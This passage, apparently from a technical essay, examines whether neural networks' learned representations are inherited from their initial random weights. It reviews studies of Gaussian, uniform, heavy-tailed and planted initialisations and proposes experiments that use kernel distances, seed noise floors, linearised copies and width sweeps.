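- Structured: the experimenter plants a pattern. For example, adding one fixed vector to the embeddings of a random half of the vocabulary gives a meaningless "concept" a linear direction before training.

Researchers have already run several partial versions of these experiments. *Approximate Gaussianity Beyond Initialisation in Neural Networks* compares 1,000 networks initialised with Gaussian weights with 1,000 initialised with uniform weights. Each had three hidden layers of ten units and learned to recognise handwritten digits. The two groups reached average accuracies of 89% and 90%. Training changed 13 summary statistics of the weight matrices by an average of 64 standard errors in the Gaussian group and 234 in the uniform group.

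Measuring movement in standard errors accounts for much of the gap between the two groups, in which the uniform group seems to have moved almost four times as far as the Gaussian group. In the last of the three matrices studied, the sum of squared weights rose by about 17 in the Gaussian group and 16 in the uniform group. These changes came to 372 and 1,651 standard errors, respectively, because the uniform group's standard error was almost five times smaller. The uniform weights also started with a third of the Gaussian weights' variance, so the experiment changed the scale of the initial distribution as well as its shape. Das and colleagues found that scale alone can affect accuracy.

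Training reduced both differences. The ratio between the two sums of squares fell from 3 to about 1.4. A Gaussian model predicted the fourth powers of the uniformly initialized weights badly before training and well afterward. Trained weights can therefore look Gaussian without having started that way. However, these statistics describe weights across many runs of very narrow networks and do not directly measure representations.

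*Analyzing the Hidden Activations of Deep Policy Networks* (2021) examines representations in networks that learn to choose actions for a reward. It compares Gaussian, orthogonal, U-shaped and one-sided long-tailed initialisations. With all four, plots of the hidden activations' principal components showed an organisation related to reward. This suggests that the structure was learned rather than inherited from the initialisation, but the evidence is visual, and the inputs came from another trained network that may have supplied much of the organisation.

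In one experiment, a pattern added to the initial weights appeared to be strongly preserved. In *Effect of the initial configuration of weights on the training and function*, Jesus, Antunes and colleagues (2020) drew the letter "a" in the weight matrix between two hidden layers by setting every weight outside the letter to zero, then trained the network with SGD to classify handwritten symbols. With 512 units per layer, the letter was still clearly visible after 1,000 epochs and did not affect the final loss. With 256 units, it faded as training became unstable and the loss rose sharply.

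Jesus and colleagues concluded that SGD finds good solutions only near the initial weights, but their test measures weight distance, which is the main confound in any swap experiment. A letter stamped into the initial weights can stay visible after a rank-one update that greatly changes the output for some inputs.

### When networks forget the shape of the weights

An experiment that swaps the distribution of the initial weights and measures representations may still find no difference for a reason unrelated to the hypothesis. *Random Neural Networks in the Infinite Width Limit as Gaussian Processes* (2021) proves that wide random networks approach Gaussian processes even when their weights are not Gaussian, as long as the weights' moments meet certain conditions.

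Golikov and Yang (2022), in *Non-Gaussian Tensor Programs*, extended this universality to training. If two networks have hidden weights sampled independently from different distributions with the same mean and variance, and all their other parameters are sampled in the same way, then after any fixed number of SGD steps on the same batches, the networks converge to the same function as the width grows. The result covers both feature-learning and lazy scalings. *Infinite-width limit of deep linear neural networks* (2022) likewise assumes only independent entries with light tails, mean zero and unit variance.

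This makes a Gaussian–uniform swap harder to interpret. Wide networks would end up alike if training preserved their initial representations perfectly, because those representations were already alike at step 0. They would also end up alike if training replaced the representations completely. Finding no difference is therefore not evidence against preservation and does not show that training erased anything.

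A good experiment can use the theorem's exceptions. The distribution of the input and output weights can still affect a wide network's output, because one dimension of their matrices stays fixed as the network widens. Golikov and Yang illustrate this with a one-hidden-layer network that uses the same weights for input and output. Its nonlinearity leaves values between −1/2 and 1/2 unchanged and sets all others to zero. For an input of 1, the output is zero if every weight is +1 or −1, but approaches about 0.03 as the network widens if the weights are standard normal. The token embeddings in a language model with a fixed vocabulary are also among these exceptions.

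The theorem does not cover orthogonal matrices, because their entries depend on one another. It also does not cover planted patterns or weights with infinite variance. Infinite-variance weights can lead to non-Gaussian stable processes, which *Finite-Dimensional Gaussian Approximation for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) mentions.

### A swap that could decide the matter

Researchers should first compare the representations at step 0 and use only initializations that differ there. They can measure the distance between conjugate kernels as one minus their cosine similarity, after subtracting each layer's average activation. This distance ignores rotations, so it works for networks with different random weights. Without the subtraction, a component shared by every input would make unrelated kernels look similar.

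A wide orthogonal layer gives almost the same kernel as a Gaussian one, so orthogonal initialization mainly tests whether training preserves the spectrum. Heavy-tailed and structured initializations test representations better. *Fractional moment-preserving initialization schemes for training deep neural networks* (2020) offers one way to obtain heavy-tailed layer outputs in deep networks. Heavy tails appeared from the first training iterations in its experiments, so researchers would need to check whether training keeps producing them or only retains the original ones.

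The results would test each claim separately. Measurements at step 0 show which initializations have the linear and Gaussian structure that the initial-structure claim describes. If the nearness claim is right, each trained network's kernel will remain close to its initial kernel. If the inheritance claim is right, networks from linear, Gaussian initializations will have better concept directions than equally accurate networks from other initializations. If all the initializations lead to equally good directions, that claim is wrong, even if some of the initial structure survives training.

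A planted direction could survive training only because no gradient acts on it, like the unused third coordinate in the four-word example. Its survival would show that training can leave linear structure in place, but only a comparison of natural concepts would show whether inherited structure explains the directions researchers find.

The control is a set of networks that differ only in their random seed. The experimenter should repeat the whole comparison with both SGD and Adam, because a difference that persists under one optimiser may disappear under the other, as Das and colleagues found for the initial scale.

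### Setting a noise floor from two seeds

Suppose a researcher trains two networks from Gaussian weights, G1 and G2, and two from heavy-tailed weights, H1 and H2. The kernel distances in one layer might be:

- after training, 0.10 between G1 and G2, 0.12 between H1 and H2, and 0.14 on average across the four pairs with different starts;
- at step 0, 0.01 and 0.03 within the two groups, and 0.32 on average between them.

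The noise floor is the average distance within groups, which is 0.02 before training and 0.11 after. Subtracting it from the average distance between groups leaves 0.32 − 0.02 = 0.30 before training and 0.14 − 0.11 = 0.03 after, so about 10% of the initial difference has survived. Dividing 0.14 by 0.32 without subtracting the floor would give 44%, most of which would be variation between seeds.

Two seeds per start are enough to estimate a floor but not to establish a small effect. The two within-group distances already differ by 0.02, almost as much as the excess of 0.03. Also, four networks can be split into two pairs in only three ways, so a test that shuffles the group labels cannot give a p-value below 1/3. Five seeds per start would allow 126 splits and lower the smallest possible p-value to about 0.008.

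### Following concept directions from step 0

Another test measures concept directions at each checkpoint. The researcher subtracts the average activation on inputs without a concept from the average on inputs with it, then tests the resulting direction on new examples. Concepts that depend on context are best, since randomly initialized transformers already have directions for individual tokens.

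The comparison network is a linearised copy with the same initial weights, data and optimiser. Its hidden activations must also be linearised, so that each equals its initial value plus the first-order effect of the weight changes. The copy shows which directions training can create while the network's gradients stay fixed at their initial values. The cosine similarity between the two networks' directions is meaningful because both start from the same weights.

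There are three informative outcomes:

- The direction exists at step 0 and stays nearly the same in both networks. This would support all three claims for that concept.
- The direction is absent at step 0 but appears in both networks. Training could then have stayed near initialisation, but it created the direction, so the inheritance claim fails.
- The direction appears only in the ordinary network. Both the nearness and inheritance claims then fail for that concept, provided that the copy trained properly.

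The last condition matters because linearised networks often fit their data poorly. The researcher should compare the networks at equal training loss where possible, as well as after equal numbers of steps.

No published experiment combines all these parts, but two studies of the Pythia language models cover the tracking. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu and colleagues, 2025) uses a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that describes several checkpoints at once. Each feature has one set of activation strengths shared by all 32 checkpoints but a separate vector at each checkpoint, whose length indicates how strongly the feature is present there.

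Features that existed at step 0 dropped sharply and recovered around step 128, then gradually decayed. Most other features began to form around step 1,000 of 143,000. Feature directions before and after that point were nearly perpendicular, while later directions rotated slowly and still resembled those just after step 1,000. These results are weak support for inheritance, and the decay of the initial features is stronger evidence against it than the change of direction, because a feature that has barely formed has no well-defined direction.

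*Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tracked the readout, the matrix that turns the last hidden state into token scores, during training. It used linear probes to recognise 35 word categories, such as animal nouns, from the readout's vectors. In Pythia-160M, the probes' median accuracy on held-out words rose from 0.499 before the model was trained to 0.874 afterwards. All 35 categories were readable by step 1,000.

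Chance level is the main confound in interpreting the initial score. If 5% of words belong to a category, a probe that always answers "no" is 95% accurate. He and colleagues used balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates for members and non-members, so that probe would score 0.5. They also ran controls for their hidden-state probes, using untrained states, prompt tokens alone, random Gaussian vectors and shuffled labels. A concept direction at step 0 should count as initial structure only if it beats controls of this kind.

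Hidden states can encode a concept before the model's outputs express it. In Pythia-6.9B, a probe could tell almost perfectly by step 512 whether a sentence's subject was singular or plural, while the model's choice between verb forms was still at chance. The test should therefore measure hidden states directly. It should also fit one dictionary to all checkpoints, because dictionaries fitted separately learn partly different features and are hard to match.

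Goldwaser and Ge provide the closest evidence for the comparison with a linearised copy. They trained linear probes on the first two layers of an image classifier. Probe accuracy rose during ordinary training, but it rose more slowly and levelled off at a lower value when they updated the features only rarely.

*Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) finds that the representations of two Pythia models are organised around about 50 persistent features. In four of five cases, the inputs that activate features at the start of training predict which ones will join this group, before their directions have settled. Initialisation may therefore influence which features persist, and training the same model from several random seeds would test this. If the same kinds of feature persist for every seed, the data probably determine the selection. If the selection changes with the seed,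 initialisation plays a part, although it still does not supply the final directions.

### Sweeping width under two scalings

The nearness claim is about large networks, so it needs a test across widths. One set of networks would use the NTK scaling, a second the maximal-update scaling, and a third the rules engineers use to choose initial weights and learning rates as models grow. The lazy (NTK) set could include ResNets and transformers, because Yang and Littwin (2021) proved in *Tensor Programs IIb* that these also follow a fixed kernel under the NTK scaling as their width goes to infinity.

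The experiment measures the relative change in each layer's representations and conjugate kernel at a fixed training loss. If a layer's activations change by 40% of their size at width 256, the change under lazy scaling should fall to about 20% at width 1,024 and 10% at width 4,096. Under maximal update, it should stay near 40%. These two theoretical scalings are controls for the third set, and repeated seeds are used to estimate the noise floor.

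A steady decline in the third set would support the nearness claim, and a plateau would count against it. If the initial-structure claim is right, the untrained networks should become more linear and Gaussian as they widen. Neither result would be enough to support the inheritance claim, which also requires concept directions to remain about as good in the lazy networks as in the feature-learning ones. If the directions get worse as the lazy networks widen, preserved structure cannot explain them.

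Depth should stay fixed during the width sweep. *Wide neural networks with general weights* (2026) shows that a random network approaches its Gaussian limit if its depth grows at most logarithmically with width. If depth grows faster than that, the initial structure may change along with the width.

Residual connections can make a large change look small. Suppose a block adds an update of length 0.5 to an input of length 1, and training replaces that update with an unrelated one of the same length. If the input and the two updates are all perpendicular to each other, the block's outputs before and after training still have a cosine similarity of 1/1.25 = 0.8, even though nothing of its original computation remains. Researchers should therefore measure each block's update separately from the input it is added to.

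The optimiser can reverse the effect of width. *Approximate Gaussianity Beyond Initialisation in Neural Networks* reports that, across widths from 10 to 640 units, trained weights departed further from their initial distribution in wider networks. All the networks used Adam with a learning rate of 0.01. A typical initial weight was about 0.32 at width 10 and 0.04 at width 640, so an Adam step of 0.01 was about 3% of a weight in the narrowest network and 25% in the widest. Repeating the experiment with learning rates that shrink with width might show the opposite trend.

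Learning rates for individual layers matter too. He et al. trained models with 31 million parameters that differed only in the readout's learning rate. Raising that rate from 0.25 to 4 times its normal value moved the typical peak of the readout's features from step 128 to step 32. After 0.27 billion tokens, the losses of the fastest and slowest versions differed by 2.08 nats (the natural-logarithm unit of cross-entropy). At the end of training, after 10 billion tokens, all the losses were within 0.06 nats of one another. If a width sweep stops early, researchers could therefore mistake a difference in learning speed for a difference in how far networks eventually move.
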